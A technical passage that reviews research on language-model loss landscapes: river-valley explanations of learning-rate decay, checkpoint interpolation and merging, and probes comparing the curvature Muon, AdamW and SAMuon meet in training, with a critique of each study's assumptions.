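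Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with a river valley, a surface with steep sides and a gently descending floor. The simplest example has one direction across the valley, x, and one along it, y:

L(x, y) = ½γx² − sy,

where γ is the curvature of the walls and s the slope of the river. If the gradient noise across the valley has variance σ², a step of SGD gives

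x ← (1 − ηγ)x + η · noise, y ← y + ηs.

Each step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − ηγ)² and adds η²σ². The two effects balance when the variance is ησ²/(γ(2 − ηγ)). Multiplying by ½γ gives the average height above the river, which for small ηγ is about

¼ησ².

The curvature cancels out because steeper walls keep the weights closer to the river but raise the loss more per unit of distance. The height is proportional to the learning rate, and if there are many directions across the valley, their heights add up. The theorem by Wen and colleagues has ½ in place of ¼, but the same dependence on η. Progress along the river is also proportional to the learning rate, since each step lowers the loss along the river by ηs².

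Suppose that at the full learning rate the height is 0.2 and the river falls by 0.00001 per step. Compare this with a run at a tenth of that rate:

| Loss relative to the river at the start | Full rate | A tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| River after 10,000 steps | −0.100 | −0.010 |
| Height above the river | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Measured loss | +0.100 | +0.010 |
| Loss after 1,000 more steps of linear decay to zero | −0.105 | −0.0105 |

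The slower run looks better by 0.09 before the decay, but the faster run is ahead by almost 0.095 afterward. The sharp drop at the end reveals progress that the bouncing had hidden.

Wen and colleagues prove results of this kind for curved rivers without noise and for straight rivers with noise. They assume one river direction, with the surface curving upward in every other direction. A LLaMA network can't strictly satisfy this assumption, because its rescaling symmetries add thousands of flat directions. Wen and colleagues also define a river with many dimensions but leave its dynamics to future work.

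The account predicts that decay does not waste the progress made before it. To test this, the researchers trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, decayed the learning rate, and then returned to the full rate from the decayed checkpoint. At 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, the losses were within 0.006 of those from separate cosine runs planned for each length. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, a cosine schedule that restarted halfway ended with a loss about 0.04 higher. Keeping the learning rate high in the first half gave a better result whichever schedule they used for the second half. This fits the idea that a high rate carries the weights further along the river.

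### What a line between two checkpoints can show

Wen and colleagues also looked for the valley directly. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and saved checkpoints after 20 and 25 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Along the straight line between the two checkpoints, the loss fell and then rose. They also went back to the checkpoint at 20 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate over the next 5 billion. The loss fell smoothly all the way along the line from that checkpoint to the new endpoint.

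Both shapes follow from the model. If d is the difference between two checkpoints and the surface is quadratic, the loss halfway between them is

½(L₁ + L₂) − ⅛ dᵀHd.

When the checkpoints have bounced to unrelated positions, the last term is on average half their height above the river. If both checkpoints have a loss 0.2 above the river, the loss at the midpoint is on average 0.1 below the mean of the two ends. If the learning rate decays between the checkpoints, the first is 0.2 above the river and the second is almost on it, so the loss only falls along the line from the first to the second.

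The loss can dip between two checkpoints even if they were not on opposite walls of the valley. When there are many directions across the valley, two unrelated displacements from the river are nearly perpendicular, so the midpoint between the checkpoints is closer to the river than either checkpoint.

The line does not show that there is a river either. In a round bowl, with the same curvature in every direction, SGD at a constant learning rate would hover at some distance from the bottom. The loss would dip along a line between two of its checkpoints and fall smoothly along a line to a decayed checkpoint. But in a round bowl, decaying later would lead to the same bottom, whereas language models reach a lower loss when they train longer before the decay. The evidence for a river therefore comes from the losses after decay, and the line adds evidence that the weights were bouncing.

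The scale of the axis also affects how wide a valley looks. If one pair of checkpoints is twice as far apart as another, a valley of the same width takes up half as much of the first pair's plot.

### Uncertain tokens and steep walls

Why would a language model's loss have this shape? Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep directions come from words that are hard to predict. They illustrate this with an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. The model has a separate score for every combination of city and name, and turns a city's scores into probabilities. At the optimum, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues for one city's loss is

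1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²,

where pⱼ is the probability of name j. If 99% of the residents are called Ken and 1% have one other name, this is 0.02. If two names are equally common, it is 0.5, or 25 times as high. Near-certain facts therefore correspond to flat directions, and ambiguous continuations to steep ones.

A small model trained on such data reproduced the sharp drop in loss during decay. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on sentences naming a resident of each city, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. Decay helped more for cities whose residents had more varied names (rank correlation 0.388), and it slightly raised the loss for the predictable cities. The direction of the effect fits the explanation, but the correlation leaves most of the variation between cities unexplained, and ordinary text is much less orderly than this language.

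### Planes through the decay phase

A plane, unlike a single line, can show whether the surface is steeper in one direction than in another. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, drew such planes for a model with 210 million weights. They trained it for 26,400 steps and then lowered the learning rate to zero over 6,600 more. One axis ran from the checkpoint before the decay to the final model. The other was the direction of ten AdamW steps from the point being plotted.

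At the start of the decay, the plots show a valley running along the first axis. Halfway through, the valley is less distinct, and by the end only a basin remains. Dremov and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the river-valley hypothesis.

In the plots, the surface appears steeper along a few optimizer steps than along the route of the whole decay, which would not happen in a round bowl. But this comparison depends on the lengths of the axes, and the first axis was certain to lead downhill overall because it ends at a better model. This axis also may not follow the river. Wen and colleagues describe the decay phase as mostly moving the weights down from the walls and only a little way downstream, so the valley in the plots may run along the gentler of the hill directions.

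The same experiments also give evidence of bouncing that does not depend on the choice of plane. Dremov and colleagues measured the angle between each new gradient and AdamW's momentum. At the start of the learning-rate decay, the cosine of this angle was negative, so the new gradient tended to undo the latest steps. As the learning rate fell, the cosine became slightly positive. An optimizer that keeps overshooting the valley floor and then stops would produce this pattern.

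They also ran each decay nine times from the same checkpoint with the data in different orders. Averaging the weights of the nine final models gave a lower loss than the individual models had, and they used the difference as a measure of variance. Schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer had more variance, but their averaged models were closer to a reference solution from longer training. The best single models came from schedules in between, such as one that dropped at once to 70% of the constant rate and then fell linearly. This is the same trade-off as in the table above, where a high rate makes more progress but training then needs enough time at a low rate to remove the bouncing.

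### Schedule-free training

If the drop during decay measures the height above the river, an optimizer that already follows the river should gain nothing from a decay. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, tested this with schedule-free AdamW, which keeps a constant learning rate after warm-up. It tracks three versions of the weights:

- z takes the optimizer's steps.
- x is the running average of all the z's so far, and is the model one uses.
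- y = (1 − β)z + βx is the point at which the optimizer computes the gradient.

They trained a LLaMA-style model with 124 million weights on 6 billion tokens. At regular checkpoints, they switched to ordinary AdamW for a short phase, lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to zero. The starting rate was at most a tenth of the rates used in the main runs, so the weights could come down from the walls but had little chance to move downstream.

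The loss dropped sharply for checkpoints from ordinary AdamW but hardly changed for those from the schedule-free method with β = 0.95. With β = 0.1 or 0.5, the loss again dropped sharply, so the averaging in x does not keep the model near the river for every value of β. In those runs, y had a lower loss than x, and a moving average of recent values of y had the lowest loss.

This test is more informative than a line plot because it measures a difference in loss that does not depend on any axis. It still relies on the assumption that the short phase makes no real progress along the river. The same phase improved one optimizer and not the other, which supports that assumption.

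### Merged checkpoints and the Extra-Merge method

Checkpoints can also be averaged after training. Averaging two checkpoints removes about half of their height above the river, and averaging N unrelated ones leaves about 1/N of it. In a May 2026 study, Zhou, Wang and colleagues merged eight checkpoints of a 124-million-weight GPT-2, saved 500 steps apart, by taking the plain average of their weights. They moved this eight-checkpoint window forward one checkpoint at a time to produce a series of merged models.

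Along lines between neighbouring raw checkpoints, the loss was U-shaped, with the midpoint clearly below both ends. Between neighbouring merged models, it fell steadily. The valley account predicts both patterns if merging removes most of the bouncing across the valley and leaves the movement down it.

They also applied PCA to five consecutive merged models. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion weights, the first component explained more than 94% of the variation among merged models, while the variation among raw checkpoints was spread over several components. They concluded that merged models lie close to a single line, and argued that smoothing alone could not cause this because a smoothed random walk would remain a spherical cloud.

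But a random walk is not a spherical cloud to begin with, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein had shown. Neighbouring merged models also share seven of their eight checkpoints. For five points in a very high-dimensional space, the share of the first component can be calculated exactly:

| Kind of path | Raw checkpoints | Averages of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk without drift | 65% | 96% |
| Unrelated positions around a fixed point | 25% | 65% |

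A random walk therefore exceeds the 94% mark even when there is no river. It also passes the longer test by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in which the first component explained more than 80% of the variation among 16 merged models. For a random walk averaged over eight checkpoints, the first component explains at least 84%.

The percentages rule out pure bouncing around a fixed point. The raw checkpoints rule out a pure random walk, because they moved back and forth along their first component, whereas a high-dimensional random walk moves in one direction along its own. That leaves bouncing combined with some slower movement, but the percentages can't show whether that movement is a steady descent or wandering across flat directions.

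The loss can help decide this, because a wandering path does not show where to go next. Extra-Merge takes the first component of the last four merged models and moves along that direction, past the newest model. It moves in steps of a tenth of the latest displacement, stops when the loss is higher than at the starting point, and keeps the best model found. In the 124-million-weight GPT-2, the loss kept falling well past the last merged model. The method also had lower loss than plain merging in the larger models and in a GPT-2 trained with Muon.

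This supports a steady descent, with two reservations. First, an average of eight checkpoints is centred 3.5 intervals, or 1,750 steps, behind the newest one, so the first part of the extrapolation only catches up with the position the raw run has already reached along the river. Second, the method keeps the model with the lowest validation loss from a list of candidates that includes the merged model, so it can't do worse than merging on that measure, and only the size of the gain is evidence.

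The same problem affects the test on Pythia-12B, a public model with 12 billion weights. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was 56.88% for the raw checkpoint, 57.07% after merging and 57.47% after extrapolation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues used this average to decide how far to extrapolate, so part of the 0.40-point gain over merging may come from picking the best of several attempts.

### How width changes during training and with batch size

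The valley account gives little information about whether the walls change. Zhou, Sun and colleagues examined this in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (September 2026). They trained LLaMA-2-style models with 93 and 170 million weights on FineWeb-Edu, using AdamW and a constant learning rate after warm-up. For each run, they chose one random direction and plotted the loss along it at every checkpoint.

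At the beginning of training, the surface became flatter. The largest Hessian eigenvalues jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, while the curve along the random direction widened. Zhou, Sun and colleagues use this to explain why training needs a warm-up. When they shortened the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled around the end of it, and higher learning rates caused larger spikes. Over most of the range they tested, the best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate.

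Later, the width depended on the batch size. With batches of 0.49 million tokens the curve kept widening, while with batches of 7.8 million it mainly became deeper. After 20,480 steps, the small-batch model had a wider curve but a higher loss than the large-batch model. It had also processed only about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 160 billion, so part of the difference in depth may come from the amount of data.

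Zhou, Sun and colleagues did not scale the random direction or the Hessian eigenvalues to the size of the weights, so growth of the weights may account for part of the apparent flattening. The curves along a random direction reflect only the average curvature, so they can't show whether curvature in the steepest directions changed in the same way.

To explain the trade-off between width and depth, Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat training as a choice between basins. If a run continued long enough, it would favour the basin with the lowest value of

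F = L + ½τ log det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom, det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and τ is the noise level, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose basin A is 0.01 lower than basin B but has twice the curvature in each of 1,000 directions. The logarithms then differ by 693, and the run prefers the wider basin B once τ exceeds about 0.00003. The formula requires every eigenvalue to be positive, which the rescaling symmetries of LLaMA prevent, and no real run continues long enough to reach this equilibrium.

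The noise level predicted the training curves well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four changes to the settings after 10 billion tokens. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and changing both by a factor of 4 gave almost the same loss curve. Dividing only the learning rate by 4 gave a different one. In practice, growing the batch during training saves data. A run whose batches grew from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens ended with nearly the same loss as one that used the large batches throughout, and it needed about a quarter of the tokens.

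The river-valley picture explains this match without any choice between basins. The height above the river is proportional to ησ², so making the batch 16 times as large, which divides σ² by 16, lowers it as much as dividing the learning rate η by 16. Both changes also slow the movement downstream per token by the same factor, because a lower learning rate shortens the steps and a larger batch means fewer of them. In the GPT-2 experiment by Wen and colleagues, the loss fell smoothly along the line through the decay phase, with no hump to suggest that the weights had crossed into another basin. Plotting the loss along a line from before to after an increase in batch size would show whether it falls smoothly there too.

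## What singular-direction probes show about Muon and AdamW

Learning rate and batch size affect how far above the valley floor the weights sit. Long and colleagues attribute a larger effect to the optimizer. They conclude from slices along singular directions of the gradient that Muon takes a language model to a flatter part of the loss surface than AdamW does.

### A hundredfold fall in the spike range

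At step 100, the slices for both LLaMA-160M runs were steep. By step 10,000, the spike range (how much the loss varies along the leading direction within the window) had fallen by two orders of magnitude under Muon, while AdamW's slice was "persistently rugged". The Muon run also had a lower loss at the centre of the slice. Long and colleagues conclude that Muon "significantly flattens the macro curvature".

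That conclusion needs four premises:

- The spike range measures curvature.
- A window from −1 to 1 is comparable between runs and between checkpoints.
- One matrix, the down_proj of the tenth layer, stands for the whole model.
- The update rule caused the difference, and not the learning rate, the size of the weights or the loss level.

By the earlier formulas, the spike range depends only on the slope when the curvature along the leading direction is smaller than the slope. A hundredfold fall in the range would then mean only that the gradient's largest singular value shrank. The first premise holds only if the curvature is much larger than the slope. Long and colleagues could check this from the losses they already have.

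One result gives some reason to expect strong curvature along this direction. Wang and colleagues computed the complete Hessian for single attention matrices in a language model with 9 million weights. Each matrix has 65,536 weights, yet 88 directions of positive curvature accounted for 87% of the gradient's squared length. They used the same batch for the gradient and the Hessian. They also used only one checkpoint, so the result can't show whether the leading direction became less sharp during training.

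The premise about windows is doubtful because Muon's weights probably grew. By the earlier rough estimate, a typical Muon weight at the end of the run would be about ten times as large as AdamW's and 4.4 times as large as it was at step 100. If this growth doesn't change what the network computes, it divides slopes by the growth factor and curvatures by the square of that factor. Where the spike range comes mostly from curvature, growth alone would make Muon's final range about 100 times smaller than AdamW's and about 20 times smaller than Muon's own range at step 100. Where it comes mostly from slope, those factors would be about 10 and 4.4.

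This can happen even if no other matrix exactly offsets the growth. In a LLaMA model, down_proj adds its output to a running sum, which normalisation layers rescale before later layers use it. If all the matrices that add to this sum grow together, the normalisation cancels most of the growth. Recording the norm of down_proj at each checkpoint would show how large the effect is. Redrawing the slices with α in multiples of that matrix's largest singular value would remove much of it.

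Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of layer matters when one matrix is used to represent the whole model. In a 12-layer model with 124 million weights, they split the curvature along each optimizer's updates into contributions from single layers and from interactions between layers. Layers 1 and 12 accounted for about 70% of the difference between Adam and Muon in the single-layer contributions, layers 8 to 11 for about 28%, and layers 2 to 7 for only 2%. If LLaMA-160M, which also has 12 layers, behaves similarly, a slice in layer 4 would show little difference between the optimizers, and one in layer 12 would show a larger difference than the slice in layer 10.

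A one-matrix slice also leaves out interactions between layers. These made up about 86% of the curvature along Muon's updates early in training and 56% later. For Adam, the share fell from about 73% to 66%. Repeating the slice in several layers, and adding one line along which all the matrices move together, would test whether the one-matrix result holds for the whole network.

The last premise is the hardest to establish. The runs used very different learning rates, and Long and colleagues present them as a demonstration rather than a comparison of tuned optimizers. They compare the slices at equal step counts, when Muon had already reached a lower loss. A fairer comparison would tune both learning rates, repeat each run several times and pair checkpoints with the same loss. A more direct test would continue training from one AdamW checkpoint twice, once with each optimizer. Both continuations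 would start on the same surface, so earlier training could not explain any later difference between them.

The fall in the spike range is real for one matrix, but we can't yet conclude from it how Muon changes the loss surface, because none of the four premises has enough support.

### How long a step each direction tolerates

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues published a probe that measures how far the weights should move along each singular direction to reduce the loss as much as possible. Unlike a two-dimensional slice, this probe does not depend on a window.

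They trained a GPT-style model with 64 million weights and took checkpoints between steps 200 and 3,500, while the learning rate was constant. The optimizer was Scion, a version of Muon that scales each matrix's step according to the matrix's shape. At each checkpoint they added one new gradient to the stored momentum, as the optimizer does before a step, and decomposed the result into singular directions. Each probe moves all 72 weight matrices together, each along its own singular direction of the same rank. They measured the loss on held-out batches.

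Let Δ be the joint downhill direction for one rank, and let g and H be the gradient and Hessian on the held-out batch. On a quadratic surface, the step length that lowers the loss most is

η* = −gᵀΔ / (ΔᵀHΔ),

which is the slope divided by the curvature. A slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 5 give a best step of 0.1. The gradient supplies the slope, and one more forward pass at a distance ε supplies the curvature:

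ΔᵀHΔ ≈ (2/ε²) [L(θ + εΔ) − L(θ) − ε gᵀΔ].

Wu and colleagues used ε = 0.3 throughout, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well a quadratic approximates the loss over that distance. To check it, they searched directly for the lowest loss along 773 probe directions from both Muon and AdamW runs. The estimates agreed with the search results over more than four orders of magnitude. The median difference was about 5% in the range that matters for training, and it grew only along extremely flat directions, where the minimum's exact position hardly affects the loss.

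Nearly all the probes sloped downhill and curved upward, like the side of a bowl. Of 6,400 probes, 31 did not point downhill on the held-out batch, and only two had negative curvature, which was negligible in both cases. This fits poorly with the theory behind the LLaMA-160M slices, in which Muon's advantage comes from escaping saddle points quickly. Momentum directions tend to be sharp, so the probes could have missed negative curvature elsewhere, but there was almost none along the directions in which Muon moves.

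### A sensitive leading direction and a tolerant bulk

The best step size was about the same across most of the spectrum but much smaller for the first few ranks. The largest gap was between ranks 1 and 2. At training step 50, the best step size for rank 2 was about twice that for rank 1. Within a few hundred training steps it was about five times as large, and the ratio then held steady. The pattern was similar in a model with 124 million weights.

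A similar contrast between a sensitive leading direction and a tolerant bulk also appeared in an AdamW run, so it is not unique to Muon. The best step along the leading direction varied more between checkpoints in that run.

Wu and colleagues use this profile to explain why Muon trains faster than Adam, and Adam faster than SGD. SGD takes its longest steps along the directions with the largest singular values, which tolerate only the shortest steps. When they projected Adam's actual updates onto the singular directions, the ratio of the bulk components to the leading one was about ten times as large as under SGD, but the leading direction still dominated. Muon takes the same size step in every direction, which is closer to the measured profile but still too short for the bulk.

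The leading direction has been described as being at the edge of stability because its best step matched the step Muon was taking. This match is weaker evidence than it seems. On a quadratic surface, the loss returns to its starting value only at twice the best step, so the best step is well inside that limit.

The step length may also have caused the match. Muon's steps do not shrink near the bottom of a valley. If the bottom is much closer than one step, the weights overshoot and land on the other wall, so their distance from the bottom tends to stay comparable to the step length. The best step is the one that covers that distance. If so, lowering the learning rate would also lower the measured tolerance of the leading direction. Wu and colleagues give a similar reason for the greater variation under AdamW, whose step lengths vary. Repeating the probe at two learning rates, or after a decay,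 would show how much of the limit comes from the loss surface and how much from the optimizer.

### The same probes on the gradient's own batch

Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement using the same batch for the new gradient and the loss. The result for the leading direction hardly changed, but the best steps in the bulk became several times longer. The ratio between the most and least tolerant directions grew from nearly ten to between a hundred and a thousand. Steps along directions deep in the spectrum seemed to reduce the loss substantially, but most of that reduction disappeared on new data.

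The likely reason is the same-data bias described earlier, which matters most in the part of the spectrum where Muon differs most from Adam. The held-out reductions summed over all ranks still suggest that Muon achieves only a small fraction of the reduction possible per step. But the sum ignores interactions between the directions, and Wu and colleagues treat it only as a sign that there is room for improvement.

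Magakyan and colleagues independently found that the directions below the leading ones matter. They trained models with Muon updates that kept only the leading part of the spectrum. Keeping the top half did little harm, keeping the top quarter made training 10–20% less token-efficient, and keeping the top tenth made it about 50% less efficient. The loss was still much worse when they used full Muon for the first 125 or 250 steps before switching to the top tenth, so the lower directions also help after the start of training.

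### SAMuon

An optimizer that follows the measured profile should train faster than Muon. Wu and colleagues built one, called Spectral-Aware Muon or SAMuon. It keeps the leading direction at the length set by the learning rate and multiplies the step along direction i by

sᵢ = 1 + (γ − 1) · log i / log k

up to rank k, and by γ from there on. In the model with 124 million weights, k was 39 and the best γ was 7.07. The second direction then gets 2.1 times the leading direction's step, the tenth gets 4.8 times, and everything beyond the 39th gets about seven times. Training starts as ordinary Muon and moves to this profile over the first 30% of the run, because the gap between the leading direction and the others opens gradually. A simpler version, SAMuon-lite, singles out only the leading direction and multiplies all the others by γ.

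The table gives the final validation loss for the smallest and largest models at the smallest and largest batch sizes. The saving is the reduction in training tokens at which SAMuon still reaches Muon's final loss.

| Weights | Sequences per batch | AdamW | Muon | SAMuon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1,024 | 3.211 | 3.162 | 3.144 | 20.3% |
| 124 million | 4,096 | 3.305 | 3.195 | 3.166 | 24.0% |
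| 1 billion | 1,024 | 2.760 | 2.725 | 2.711 | 13.3% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 2.807 | 2.741 | 2.722 | 15.6% |

SAMuon beat Muon in all seven combinations of model and batch size, saving 13.3% to 24.0%. SAMuon-lite, the simpler version, saved 13.3% to 22.1%. On the largest model, SAMuon-lite added 0.5% to the time per step and SAMuon added 7.4%, so SAMuon-lite keeps more of its saving in practice. Each setting had only one run, but all the optimizers started from the same weights and used the data in the same order.

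The savings were smaller in larger models, but size may not be the only cause. Those models also trained on fewer tokens per weight, and Wu and colleagues did not retune γ for them.

SAMuon's success is the best evidence that the profile matters for training. At a batch size of 2,048, tuned Muon and SAMuon took equally long steps along the leading direction, yet SAMuon used 23.8% fewer tokens on the smallest model. Longer steps along the other directions were therefore enough to produce the saving. At the other two batch sizes, the best Muon setting took a step along the leading direction 1.4 times as long as SAMuon's. This suggests that the leading direction sets only a soft limit on step size, which Muon can exceed when doing so lets it move further along all the others.

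The result is hard to reconcile with HTMuon, which improved on Muon by taking slightly shorter steps along small singular directions, whereas SAMuon takes much longer ones. The two were tested on different models, and running both on the same model would be a useful check on the measured profile.

### Curvature along each optimizer's own steps

While Wu and colleagues measured single directions, Wang and colleagues measured whole updates. They trained a 124-million-weight model with each optimizer, choosing both learning rates by grid search, and compared checkpoints with the same validation loss. They split the effect of each update Z into the slope term and the curvature penalty from the first section, and divided out the length of the update to get the normalised directional sharpness:

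S(Z) = ⟨Z, H[Z]⟩ / ‖Z‖².

The two optimizers had similar slope terms and update lengths. At equal loss, Adam's directional curvature along the update was 1.76 times Muon's on average, so its curvature penalty was larger by about the same factor and each Adam step lowered the loss by less. At equal training steps, the ratio was 2.94. Comparing the optimizers at equal steps, as in the LLaMA-160M slices, therefore made the difference look considerably larger.

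Muon's steps can follow directions with less curvature than gradient descent's. Suppose a quadratic surface has ten directions, one with curvature 100 and slope 3, and nine with curvature 1 and slope 1. A gradient-descent step is proportional to the slopes, so half its squared length lies along the sharp direction, and the directional curvature is ½ × 100 + ½ × 1 = 50.5. Muon moves equally far along all ten directions, so only a tenth of its squared length lies along the sharp one, and the directional curvature is 10.9. With the step length that lowers the loss most for each method, gradient descent lowers it by 0.18 and Muon by 0.66.

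Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for surfaces with two levels of curvature, provided the gradient leans towards the sharp directions. The proof covers gradient descent but not Adam, though in their simulations Adam behaved more like gradient descent than like Muon.

In the example, both optimizers start from the same point on the same surface, so meeting less curvature per step is not evidence that an optimizer has reached a flatter region. In the real measurements, each optimizer followed its own path, so the ratio of 1.76 could reflect the choice of direction, the region or both. Computing an Adam update and a Muon update at the same checkpoint would separate the two effects. In Stupariu and Manolache's image classifiers, Muon ended at points with larger Hessian eigenvalues than Adam did, which suggests that direction can matter more than region.

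Making word frequencies more uneven widened the gap in directional curvature between Adam and Muon. Wang and colleagues generated text from an artificial grammar and made common words progressively more dominant. Adam's directional curvature rose from 1.63 to 2.38, while Muon's rose from 1.00 to 1.25, with all values measured relative to Muon's on the most even data. Natural language also has a few very common words and many rare ones, so this effect may partly explain Muon's advantage in language models.

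### The same-batch objection to the 1.76 ratio

Wu and colleagues object that this comparison measured curvature on the same batch that had just produced the update, and reduced the whole spectrum to one number. The second objection is fair, but it does not make the number wrong. Measuring on the same batch is a more serious problem and affects the two parts of the result differently.

The similarity between the slope terms is the finding least likely to hold on new data. Muon puts more of its step into the bulk, where the loss on a batch's own data overstates the benefit of moving. On new data, Muon's slope term might be smaller than Adam's, which would reduce its advantage per step.

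The effect on the curvature ratio is harder to predict. The latest batch contributed 20% of Adam's averaged gradient but only 5% of Muon's, because the two runs used different momentum settings. A batch's own gradient tends to point along directions in which that batch's loss is sharply curved. Measuring on the same batch could therefore raise Adam's value more than Muon's, making the ratio of 1.76 too high. Wu and colleagues do not give a corrected ratio, but computing H[Z] on a second batch would be enough to find one.

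### A flatter direction that still limits the step

If Muon flattens the leading direction, why would that direction still be the one that tolerates the shortest step? The two statements concern different quantities. The spike range depends on the absolute size of slope and curvature, whereas the best step depends on their ratio. An invented example shows how the two can come apart:

| | Slope | Curvature | Best step | Spike range |
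|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, leading direction | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Early, bulk direction | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Late, leading direction | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Late, bulk direction | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Between the early and late checkpoints, every slope and curvature falls by a factor of 100. The spike range along the leading direction falls by the same factor, as in the Muon run of Long and colleagues. The largest tolerable step is still 0.1 along the leading direction and 0.5 in the bulk, the fivefold gap that Wu and colleagues found. The leading direction therefore continues to limit the step, even though the surface is flatter in absolute terms.

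Conversely, the best step can shrink a lot while the spike range hardly changes. If the slope along the leading direction fell from 0.5 to 0.005 and nothing else changed, the best step would shrink from 0.1 to 0.001, but the spike range would only fall from 3.0 to 2.5.

The two findings are compatible, but Muon does not remove the contrast between the leading direction and the rest. Wu and colleagues tracked the leading direction's share of the total curvature over all singular directions. Under Muon, this share rose from about 70% to between 85% and 95% over the first few hundred steps, and the leading direction's share of the squared singular values rose similarly. Muon equalises its steps across singular directions, but the gradients remain very unequal.

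It is still unknown whether the absolute curvature falls as it does in the invented example. Wu and colleagues report best steps and shares, which stay the same if all slopes and curvatures shrink by the same factor. They measured 72 matrices in checkpoints taken at a constant learning rate, while the final slice from Long and colleagues covers one matrix after the rate had dropped. Publishing separate values for slope and curvature at the same checkpoints, along with the weight norms, would connect the two sets of measurements.

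### A fast start and a less precise finish

Fixed step lengths also explain why Muon's advantage can fade late in training. Shen, Shi and colleagues analysed this with a river-valley model in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (June 2026). The task is to recover a hidden matrix from measurements. Its directions fall into three groups: the signal, a set of strong but irrelevant directions, and a weak bulk. Progress on the signal corresponds to moving along the river, and the other two groups form the hills.

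In the simplest version, the groups do not interact. Suppose that an unwanted component starts at size β₀ and has curvature κ. With infinitely small steps, its size after time t is

gradient descent: β(t) = β₀ / (1 + 4κβ₀t),
Muon: β(t) = (√β₀ − t)², until it reaches zero.

For β₀ = 1, Muon removes the component completely at t = 1, whatever its curvature. By then, gradient descent has reduced it to 0.2 if κ = 1, but only to 0.96 if κ = 0.01, and it never reaches zero. The two optimizers can run at different learning rates, so these times are not comparable, but Muon keeps its speed along weakly curved directions and close to the solution, where gradient descent slows down.

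Because steps have finite length, this constant speed becomes a drawback near the minimum. On the loss ½x², starting from x = 0.11, Muon with a step length of 0.02 reaches 0.01 after five steps, then alternates between −0.01 and 0.01 indefinitely. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 is only at 0.065 after five steps, but reaches 0.0006 by step 50. Momentum makes this worse for Muon because it can carry the weights another step in the same direction after they pass the minimum. Shen and colleagues prove that Muon's safe step length shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, while gradient descent's does not.

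They argue that Adam behaves more like gradient descent in this respect, which is less obvious because Adam also rescales its gradients. This may be because Adam divides by a running average that includes gradient noise. Near the solution, the noise keeps this average large while the gradient itself shrinks, so the useful part of the step shrinks too.

To test the idea, Shen and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with 250 million weights using Muon at a constant learning rate, then switched to AdamW near the end. In runs of 20,000 steps, switching at step 16,000, 18,000 or 19,000 gave a lower validation loss than using Muon alone, whether at a constant learning rate or with either of two kinds of decay. In runs of 15,000 steps, later switches, up to step 14,000, generally gave better results.

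These results fit the theory, but changing the optimizer can also change the length of the steps. If AdamW's steps were shorter than Muon's, the switch worked partly as a sudden learning-rate decay. A run that kept Muon but cut its learning rate at the switch point to match AdamW's step length would show whether AdamW itself adds anything.

The same mechanism could also explain the collapse of the spike range without any change in the curvature of the surface. While the learning rate is constant, Muon bounces along steep directions at a distance from the bottom roughly proportional to its step length, and the slope there is proportional to that distance. The last slice came after the learning rate had dropped a hundredfold. If the weights had time to settle, the slope along such a direction would also fall by a factor of about 100, and so would the spike range where it depends mainly on slope.

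AdamW's learning rate fell by the same factor, so its slope should have dropped too, unless the bfloat16 rounding described earlier erased its small final updates and left the weights on the valley walls.

The slices at steps 4,000 and 10,000 help distinguish these explanations, because the learning-rate decay began between them, at step 9,000. If Muon's spike range had already collapsed by step 4,000, the decay can't be the cause. If most of the fall came later, the next experiments would be to repeat the last 1,000 steps from a saved checkpoint without lowering the learning rate, and to rerun AdamW's decay with 32-bit weights.
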